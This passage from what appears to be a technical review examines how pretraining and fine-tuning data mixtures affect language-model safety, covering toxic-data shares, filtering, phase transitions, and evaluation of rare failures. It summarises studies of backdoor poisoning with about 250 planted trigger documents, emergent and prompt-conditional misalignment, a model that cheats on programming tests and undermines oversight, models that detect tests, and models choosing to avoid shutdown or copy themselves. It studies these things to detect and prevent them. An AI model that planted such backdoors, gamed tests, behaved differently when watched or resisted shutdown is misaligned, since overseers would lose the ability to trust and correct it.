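| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| 10% | Supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| 0% | Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
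| 10% | Preference optimisation | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic in nearly every comparison. The benefit was large for weak steering and preference optimisation but small for supervised fine-tuning, which is the most common way to add refusals. Strong steering of the clean model raised loss about as much as medium steering of the model trained with 4chan text. At those settings, the model trained with 4chan text was much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen but no less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

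Steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up about 10% of the pretraining data, and toxicity rose again above that. Kenneth Li and colleagues warn that the best share likely differs for other models and should be found by experiment.

Their evidence on harmful requests is weaker. GCG attacks succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. If we treat the prompts as independent samples, the 7.5-point gap between the models is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

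Two earlier observations also favour keeping such text. Longpre and colleagues (2023), cited by Kenneth Li and colleagues, found that filtering toxic text made a model worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most of the subjects they tested. Meta's developers remarked that their models pretrained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer safety examples in fine-tuning. If that holds more widely, the right share of safety data in fine-tuning depends on how strictly the developer filtered the pretraining corpus, and the result of Meta's fine-tuning sweep for Llama 2 may not apply to a heavily filtered model.

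### The case for removal

The case for removal is stronger when the danger comes from specialist knowledge. Writing an insult takes little knowledge, and a model can probably learn to do it from small amounts of text. Helping with a biological weapon requires facts that a model may never learn if the corpus leaves them out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. They present the filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for models whose parameters anyone can download. Learned refusals protect such models less, as the 79.5% result for safety reflections shows.

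Sam and colleagues describe their run on safe text alone as equivalent to this kind of filtering, but the comparison is loose. Their classifiers removed everything from mild swearing to violent threats, while O'Brien and colleagues targeted one field of knowledge. Sam and colleagues also tested whether a model would comply with a harmful request, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could. A model without knowledge of a dangerous technique might still be willing to describe it, but its answer would be useless.

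A filter can also miss knowledge that the model can work out. Jinhan Li and colleagues studied this with invented drugs and medical effects. The models were allowed to explain what a drug does, even if the effect was dangerous, because a patient might need to know about side effects. They were not allowed to name a drug that would cause a given dangerous effect. A model could still learn to do this by combining two permitted skills. It could state that drug B causes heart failure, and it had learned from harmless examples how to name a drug from its effect.

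The researchers trained a 135-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens for each approach. All the models learned to refuse direct requests for harm. The researchers then wrote the start of each model's answer or fine-tuned the model on harmless questions, and counted how often it named a correct drug.

| Treatment of pretraining text | Harm after a started answer | Harm after harmless fine-tuning |
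|---|---|---|
| Remove statements that go from a dangerous effect to a drug | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite those statements with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove all mention of dangerous effects | near 0% | near 0% |
| Remove the same statements as in the first row and add reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

After narrow filtering, the model could still reconstruct the forbidden answers. Removing all mention of dangerous effects almost completely prevented this, but it also lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of this loss was unavoidable because some permitted questions were about dangerous side effects, which the model had never read about.

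In this experiment, rewriting was worse than narrow removal, whereas Maini and colleagues found rewriting better than removal. The difference probably comes from what the rewrites contained. Those in the invented world still included which drug caused the harm, so the model could learn that fact regardless of the warning. Many of Maini's rewrites were about subjects such as racism or violence, where the facts are not dangerous in themselves. A developer might therefore remove technical instructions for causing serious harm and rewrite text whose main problem is its attitude or wording. No study has yet tested this combination against either approach alone.

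### Pretraining text about AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, raised the share of text that described AI systems behaving well. According to the summary by Jinhan Li and colleagues, this made the model substantially less likely to take misaligned actions, meaning actions against the wishes of the people it serves. The subtitle, "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment", indicates that descriptions of AI behaving badly can have the opposite effect.

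This kind of text doesn't have to contain harmful requests or refusals, so an estimator whose target set consists of refusals might give it almost no share of the mixture. The target set would also need to include situations in which the model chooses between good and bad actions.

Writing about AI would also be hard to define as a source, because it appears in news, fiction, research papers and forum posts. A developer who groups documents by website can't change its share without changing the share of much other text. Grouping by topic would help, but a topic called "artificial intelligence" would still mix stories about trustworthy assistants with stories about robots that kill people.

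### Outcomes and choice of share

The studies often seem to disagree about the same question when they measured different things.

| Study | Change to pretraining text | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Labels with preference scores | Toxicity |
| Maini and colleagues | Rewrites, refusals, moral education and tags | Harmful answers before and after fine-tuning, over-refusal |
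| Sam and colleagues | Start date of the same safety data | Harmful answers, over-refusal, separation of safe and harmful text |
| Kenneth Li and colleagues | More toxic forum posts | Toxicity before and after treatment, GCG attacks |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Removal of dual-use biology | Dangerous knowledge and resistance to tampering |
| Jinhan Li and colleagues | Regular safety reflections | Harmful answers under attack, over-refusal |
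| Tice and colleagues | More text about well-behaved AI | Misaligned actions |

None of the four studies with detailed results here reports using a proxy model to choose the safety share for a larger target model. Maini and colleagues let the amount of harmful web text largely determine how much they could rewrite or turn into refusals, and they chose the tag rate from three values. Sam and colleagues picked the start dates by hand. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a range of toxic shares directly on models of a single size.

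Jinhan Li and colleagues came closest to a proxy experiment when they varied the length of the passages between reflections. They trained models with 360 million parameters on 25 billion tokens each. When the attacker started the answer, the models complied 21% of the time with reflections every 100 words, 27% with 200, 39% with 300 and 33% with 1,000. The main models used 100 words, but the researchers present the smaller runs as an ablation, not as how they chose that setting.

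Testing a proxy straight after pretraining could lead a developer to the wrong conclusion. The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic but the treated model less toxic. Reflections in pretraining alone made the base model safer, but not the fine-tuned one. In Maini's study, the benefit of safety pretraining almost disappeared after the first round of fine-tuning and reappeared after the second. The proxy would therefore have to go through the same later stages as the target model before testing. This is practical if the proxy is large enough to follow instructions and refuse, because fine-tuning a small model takes little compute compared with pretraining it.

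There is some evidence that the results would transfer to larger models. Jinhan Li and colleagues repeated their comparison with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At every size, attacks succeeded least often when the reflections were in both pretraining and fine-tuning. But among models that had reflections only in fine-tuning, the larger ones were better at recognising unsafe text and closed part of the gap. A small proxy model could therefore rank the two approaches correctly but overstate how much a large model would gain from reflections in pretraining.

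## Theory and experiments on very small shares of data

Safety data often makes up far less than 1% of a pretraining corpus, and the harmful text that gets past a filter may make up even less. Most of the estimators described so far assume that a source's effect changes smoothly with its share. In the one-step formula behind DoGE and FastMix, halving a source's share halves its contribution to the target loss, and LinMix assumes the same over a whole training run.

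Experiments have found exceptions in which a model learns almost nothing from a source until that source's share of the data passes a threshold, and others in which a few hundred documents in a very large corpus change the model's behavior.

### A critical share for facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people with educational web pages. Each biography gave a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, so a model could know these details only by memorising them. The wording changed each time a biography appeared. In the test, the model had to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and only an exact match counted as correct.

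The table shows the results for a model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Share of biographies | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores about 0.4%, so the model learned nothing useful from the biographies when they made up a fifth of its training text. Gu and colleagues call the abrupt change a phase transition, and the share at which it happens is the critical share. A 410-million-parameter model trained with four times as many biographies had a sharper transition. Its score rose from near zero at a 30% share to about 80% at a 40% share.

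More training did not help much below the critical share. At a 20% share, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens of training, which included each biography about 3,000 times. As the share fell from 80% to 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to one over the share. Below 40%, it grew much faster, perhaps faster than exponentially.

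Model size has a threshold too. With the share fixed, small models learned almost none of the biographies, and accuracy jumped to over 60% once the model passed a critical size. The critical size was lower when the share was higher.

The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly. Scoring proxies by loss instead of accuracy, as Olmix does, helps if the proxy is slowly improving, but it can't reveal learning that has not started.

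### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold with the same assumption as Li, Gu and Zhang, that a model uses its limited capacity for whatever lowers the average loss most. Suppose one more unit of capacity lowers the loss by 0.003 if it goes to web text and by 0.002 if it goes to facts. The model uses that unit for web text, and the next one too, so it stores no facts. If the developer doubles the share of facts in the data, a unit used for facts lowers the loss by 0.004, more than it would for web text, so the model stores many of them.

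To turn this into a formula, let r be the share of the fact source and p the probability that a given fact comes up when the model trains on that source. Capacity spent on facts lowers the loss at a rate of r·p per unit. For web text, Gu and colleagues assume the usual power law, in which the loss is C + A·M^(−α). An extra unit of capacity therefore lowers the average loss by (1 − r)·A·α·M^(−α−1), which shrinks as the model grows. Facts are worth storing when:

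r·p > (1 − r)·A·α·M^(−α−1)

When r is small, the factor (1 − r) is close to one, and the critical share is proportional to:

1 / (p · M^(α+1))

The product r·p is the frequency of a single fact in the whole mixture, so the threshold frequency for a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A larger model can learn rarer facts because it has already learned most of what it easily can from web text.

The researchers tested the formula with 10,000 biographies divided into 100 groups, with some groups appearing much more often than others. For each model size, they looked for the group at which accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold frequency fell as model size increased, following a power law with an exponent of 1.152. The theory predicted 1.283, based on how the loss on web text fell with model size. The researchers also tested released models, using monthly page views of Wikipedia articles to estimate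 how often facts appear in training text. They found a similar pattern, although the slope varied between model families.

### A worked example with a proxy

Suppose a proxy with 100 million parameters starts to learn a source of facts when the source makes up 5% of the mixture. With the measured exponent, making the model ten times larger divides this critical share by 10^1.152, or about 14.

| Model size | Critical share |
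|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% |
| 1 billion | 0.35% |
| 10 billion | 0.025% |

If the developer is considering a share of 1%, the proxy will learn nothing from the source. Its scores on other tasks may fall slightly, because the source has displaced other text. A regression over many such proxies would give the source a zero or negative coefficient. Yet a 1-billion-parameter model would learn the facts at the same share, which is well above the minimum it needs.

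The exponent is uncertain, and other results from Gu and colleagues suggest a weaker effect. In their 32-billion-token runs, the 410-million-parameter model began to learn biographies at about a quarter to a third of the frequency the 70-million-parameter model needed, while the power law predicts about an eighth. The larger model was trained less relative to its size, which may explain the difference, but the figures in the table are still too uncertain for a developer to rely on for a real source.

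Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's score on a small source may provide little or no information about larger models. A developer could include some proxy runs in which the source has a very large share, as RegMix does, to check that the proxy can learn it at all. The developer could then find the critical share at two or three proxy sizes and use the results to roughly estimate it for the target model. This takes more runs than a standard regression, and the estimate is still an extrapolation.

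### Fewer facts, repeated more often

The formula also implies that removing some of the facts from a small source lowers the critical share for the rest. If a source contains S equally common facts, p is proportional to 1/S, so the critical share is proportional to S.

Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture in which 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the data. The model learned nothing from the full set. When they removed some of the biographies, they kept the share at 20%, so each remaining one appeared more often.

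| Biographies kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The researchers measured accuracy on the biographies they kept. With 720,000 biographies, the model learned about as many facts as 290,000 biographies contain, compared with almost none from the full set. Adding short summaries of the facts also worked, because they can repeat a fact in few tokens. When real Wikipedia biographies made up 10% of the training data, adding summaries equal to 30% of the source's length multiplied the number of learned facts by about 20.

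If models learned refusals the way they learn biographies, a developer with very little safety data would do better to cover a few kinds of harm many times each than many kinds once each. That would conflict with the fine-tuning experiments of Li, Yu and colleagues, in which broader coverage made models safer. But safety data was a large part of their small fine-tuning set, so its share may have been well above any threshold.

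Gu and colleagues tested facts and two simple reasoning tasks (finding the slope between two points and the largest number in a list). Both reasoning tasks had similar transitions. They did not test refusals, which may take much less capacity than a list of unrelated birth dates because the same sentence can answer thousands of requests. Real safety data is also varied, and they expect transitions to be less visible in varied sources because different items have different thresholds. The average score could then rise smoothly while the model learned nothing about the rarest kinds of harm.

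### Around 250 planted documents

Someone who can publish text on the web could try to plant documents that teach a model to behave badly when its input contains a certain phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would become harder as corpora grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

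The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was to produce meaningless text after a particular phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without fine-tuning.

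The models did not learn the behaviour from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion tokens), it would be about one token in 14 million. No model in the study trained on nearly that much text, so we don't know whether 250 documents would still be enough.

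Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they planted examples of a model complying with harmful requests that contained a certain phrase. The number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the number of ordinary examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of examples decided the outcome in 161 fine-tuning runs, but the minimum was near 750 and the training loss gave no warning. In a harder test, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a behaviour planted at a 0.0005% share showed only weakly after post-training, in a single run. Benchmark scores did not change even at a 0.1% share. The number of examples needed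 therefore seems to depend on what the model has to learn and how much training follows.

### Why one result depends on share and the other on count

The two findings are closer than they first appear. Gu and colleagues mostly changed the share while keeping the model the same size, whereas Souly and colleagues increased the model and the corpus together. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the power law for facts also predicts a nearly constant count:

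necessary count = threshold frequency × tokens ∝ M^(−1.152) × M = M^(−0.152)

From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the share needed would fall by a factor of about 35, but the number of documents needed would fall by only 37%. If 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, about 157 would be enough for the largest. Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500, so their experiment could not have detected that difference. This calculation is only a rough consistency check, because it applies a law for biographies to a planted behaviour.

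The biographies also contain far more to learn than the planted documents. At a 20% share, each of the 320,000 biographies made up about 0.00006% of the smaller model's training text. The 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the text for the 13-billion-parameter model, and all of them trained the same behaviour. That behaviour was therefore more than twice as frequent as any single biography, in a model nearly 200 times as large. The threshold depends on the frequency of each separate thing the model has to learn, and the share of a whole source can be a poor measure of that frequency.

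Souly and colleagues offer two tentative explanations of their own. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the greater amount of ordinary text. A model may also need a certain number of training steps that include planted text. In their experiments, when each batch contained many planted examples, the model had to see more of them in total before the behaviour appeared.

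In the fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in ordinary data hardly mattered for a model of fixed size, although the capacity argument implies that it should matter once the planted examples become rare enough. Perhaps they never became that rare, since a single link between a phrase and a behaviour takes little capacity and ordinary text rarely contradicts it. Later training on clean text slowly weakened one of the planted behaviours.

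Refusal data may have both properties. The fixed refusal sentences that Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested took about 100 steps to learn, much as a single planted behaviour would. Recognising hundreds of kinds of harm is more like learning many biographies. A model could therefore learn the wording of a refusal from a tiny share of the data without learning when to refuse.

Some effects grow gradually with the share of the data, rather than appearing suddenly or depending on a fixed count. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on planted comments that favoured one of two competing names. In a 65-million-parameter model, the preference for the favoured name rose by 3.0 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01%, and 18.6 points at 0.1%. Because a share 100 times larger had only about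 six times the effect, scaling down the result at 0.1% in proportion would badly underestimate the effect at 0.001%. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it at the highest share, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%.

### Why the average loss may not show a small bad share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the damage bad data does to a model's performance on ordinary text is normally proportional to the square of the bad data's share. The proof assumes that the training loss depends smoothly on that share and that the model would have reached the lowest loss on clean text without the bad data.

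In a model with one parameter θ, the clean loss can rise with the square of the share of bad data. Let the clean loss be θ²/2 and the loss on bad data (θ − 1)²/2. If the bad data has share ε, the total loss is lowest at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ε²/2. With 10% bad data, the parameter moves by 0.1 and the clean loss rises by 0.005. With 1%, the parameter moves by 0.01, which is ten times less, and the clean loss rises by 0.00005, which is 100 times less.

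This is a reason to expect that the average loss won't reveal a small share of bad data, even before any abrupt change. The pattern is less regular in real models. When Halder and colleagues pretrained language models with different amounts of corrupted text, the damage followed a power law, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and length of training. They propose that rare, extreme examples in natural text violate the proof's smoothness assumption. They also used larger shares than Souly and colleagues and did not measure planted behaviours, so their experiments don't show how a behaviour and the average loss change together.

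### Emergent misalignment

The planted behaviours above appear in the situations they were planted for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that bad training data can also have much wider effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws, and the resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

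Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with insecure code and with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Their 44 test questions included what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. One model trained on bad car advice answered the money question by suggesting a bank robbery.

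A further experiment varied the fraction of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. With health advice, broad misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it took 75% insecure answers, and even then the effect was mild. The fraction of bad data that causes harm can therefore depend on the subject.

Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to study the models' internal features. One feature responded to text by morally dubious characters, and increasing its activation made GPT-4o misbehave. This feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the misalignment score on the test questions was still 0%.

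Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, put the threshold much higher. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers in health, finance, law and code. Their graphs show a noticeable effect on moral alignment only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and no effect for code. The text of the paper contradicts itself on whether 10% to 25% wrong answers do any harm. They also tested at temperature 0, which always picks the most probable next token, so a model that would misbehave in one sampled answer out of ten could easily pass.

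### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

A more serious problem is that diluting bad data can leave the misbehaviour in place and make it harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary chat requests. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

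| Study and bad data | Rest of the mixture | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, health advice | Correct health advice | Ordinary | Misaligned from 25% bad data |
| Wang and colleagues, code | Secure code | Ordinary | Mildly misaligned at 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, health, finance and law | Correct answers | Ordinary | Noticeable effect above 75% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code | Helpful chat | Ordinary | Under 0.4% misaligned answers up to 90% bad data |
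| Dubiński and colleagues, code | Helpful chat | Formatted as Python | 22.3% misaligned answers at 20% bad data, 25.0% at 90% |

In the last row, more than quadrupling the share of bad data added less than three percentage points to the misbehaviour rate. The misbehaviour was already present at 20%, and the prompt affected it much more than the share did. Some misalignment remained in mixtures with only 5% insecure code. On individual questions, adding more bad data sometimes made misbehaviour less common, so a smooth curve for the average would hide much of the pattern.

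A likely reason is that the bad and good examples looked different. If all the bad answers are code and all the good ones are chat, a model can fit both by behaving badly only when the prompt looks like a programming task. Dubiński and colleagues found the same thing with less obvious differences. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

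The original insecure-code models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so a developer could have had some warning from a benchmark. The fish-recipe model did as well as the original GPT-4o, so a developer who compared mixtures using the standard questions and TruthfulQA would have found nothing wrong with it.

A small amount of good data can suppress the general misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but it may leave behaviour in narrower situations unchanged. Wang and colleagues took a model that had trained on insecure code and trained it on 120 secure answers, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers on their test. Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 helpful chat examples. These models also passed the standard test, but they still misbehaved when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

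Unrelated data does not always suppress the general effect either. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding ordinary chat to training data containing bad advice on money, medicine and sports slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but never eliminated it. The subject of the bad advice affected misalignment much more than whether the mixture contained chat.

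A mixture estimator could give a positive share to a source of insecure code if the target set's programming tasks test only whether the programs work. The developer would have to add security checks to the target set, as well as questions on unrelated subjects formatted as programming tasks. Few people would think to add those questions without having read these studies.

A small proxy may also identify the wrong examples to remove. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated which training examples contribute most to emergent misalignment. The estimates for different models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. A proxy could therefore help sort harmful examples from good ones, but its ranking of the most harmful ones would be less reliable for the target model.

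### From planted data to natural data

Researchers can prove that a test misses a behaviour by planting data in the corpus, because they know what they added and which prompt should reveal its effect. If the behaviour appears with that prompt but the usual scores have not changed, the test failed to detect a real effect. One clear case is enough to show this, so these experiments are convincing even with small models and artificial behaviours.

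Estimating how often natural data causes such problems is much harder. At 1,680 tokens per document, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would have about 3.5 billion documents. Very many patterns must occur in at least 250 of them, and most do not become dangerous behaviours. Planted documents all link one unusual phrase to one behaviour, and hardly anything else in the corpus contradicts them, whereas harmful web text is varied and plenty of other text contradicts it. Since 250 documents can be enough under conditions that favour the attack, developers can't treat that number as a limit on how many bad documents are safe to leave in.

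The bad advice in the misalignment experiments was also artificial. Language models wrote it on request, and it often made up most of the fine-tuning set. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This is mildly reassuring, but their test questions did not include matched prompts like those Dubiński and colleagues later used.

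Wang and colleagues also studied a more realistic case, a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. This can happen during normal reinforcement learning if the tests are easy to fool. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and more attempts to undermine oversight on other tests. The feature linked to dubious characters was also more active than before.

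Monitoring such features might help developers find problems without knowing in advance which prompts would reveal them. But Wang and colleagues identified this feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and confirmed its role by checking the models' answers. They do not know how well the method would work for misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

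## Testing for dangerous behaviours that occur rarely

Even a developer who knows which behaviour to look for can miss it if very few prompts produce it. A rare failure hardly changes an average score, and a test of ordinary size may not include any prompt that triggers it.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose safety prompts have 30% of the weight in the target set (a q of 0.3), and 1 in 1,000 of them is about one especially dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. That category then has 0.03% of the total weight. If a model trained on mixture A has a loss of 0.5 on safe answers in the category and one trained on mixture B has a loss of 3.5, the difference adds only 0.0009 to B's target loss. If B's loss on general text is 0.0013 lower than A's, the two mixtures tie, even though B's model typically gives each token of a safe answer about a twentieth of the probability that A's does.

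Attack success rates have the same weakness. If one model always helps with requests in this category and another never does, their average attack success rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, or one prompt in a test of 1,000. In a one-run method, the category's gradient has a weight of 0.0003 in the target gradient, so a data source that reduces only this danger would get almost no share of the mixture.

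Meta's developers looked at the lowest safety scores in the Llama 2 sweep as well as the mean, which helps. But bad answers show up among the lowest scores only if the test set contains prompts that produce them.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

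(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 10 million similar requests a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but these tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million tests without a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on such estimates, argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

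A clean result is also little help in choosing between mixtures. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, and a model that fails once in a million has a 99.9% chance. At 10 million requests a day, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 10 times.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Twenty rewordings of each of 50 requests are not 1,000 independent tests. Requests written for a test may also differ from those users send, in which case the bound applies only to requests like those in the test.

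### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how closely OpenAI's tests resembled real use. They had a model label conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave better during a test than in real use.

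They then tried a more realistic test. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automatic graders checked these answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, the researchers could also compare the method with a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before. In those categories, the method was right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A developer who compares mixtures only on difficult prompts could therefore easily choose the wrong one for ordinary users.

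The predicted rates in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were usually close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the real product.

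A test that uses realistic prompts can still miss rare behaviours if it includes too few conversations. OpenAI says the replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to that prompt shows the behaviour. This shows how close the model came to failing, whereas a single answer only shows whether it failed that time.

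Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. As the number of prompts grows, the highest one found so far tends to rise, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37. Unlike a probability, the score has no upper limit, so it can keep rising in a straight line.

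Their reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the part of statistics concerned with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the fraction of draws above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. If S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts with a score above ψ, then for high scores:

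log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative

The score that one prompt in n exceeds is found by setting S to 1/n:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, which extreme value theory does not guarantee. They argue that drawing more prompts and keeping the best is a kind of optimisation, like training, in which the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation rises. They then test the assumption by experiment.

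To make a forecast, they fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has a score above −2.5, and one in 1,000 has a score above −2.0. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.5, so the line reaches −1.0 at one prompt in 100,000 and 0 at one in 10 million. These four scores correspond to probabilities of 0.0005%, 0.06%, 6.6% and 37%. A test with 1,000 prompts and one answer to each would almost certainly find no failures, yet the forecast is that a deployment with 10 million prompts will include one that causes a failure more than a third of the time.

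The same line gives the fraction of prompts above a chosen threshold. It also gives the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one prompt elicits a dangerous behaviour can be high even if no single prompt is likely to elicit it. With 10,000 prompts that each have a 0.01% chance of eliciting the behaviour, that probability is 63%.

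### The behaviours and the errors

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, first tested requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each chemical or topic. The researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, which can be computed without generating thousands of answers. For two Claude models and their base versions, they made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts, then compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 other prompts.

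They also tested for misaligned actions. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to gain power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

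| Forecast | Error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: fraction of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: fraction of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

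An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety decision, though the probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. Forecasts of the highest probability for dangerous information were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The errors for misaligned actions were tiny partly because a model choosing between two options often gives the bad one a substantial probability. When the bad option's probability was no higher than one half on any test prompt, the error was 0.19.

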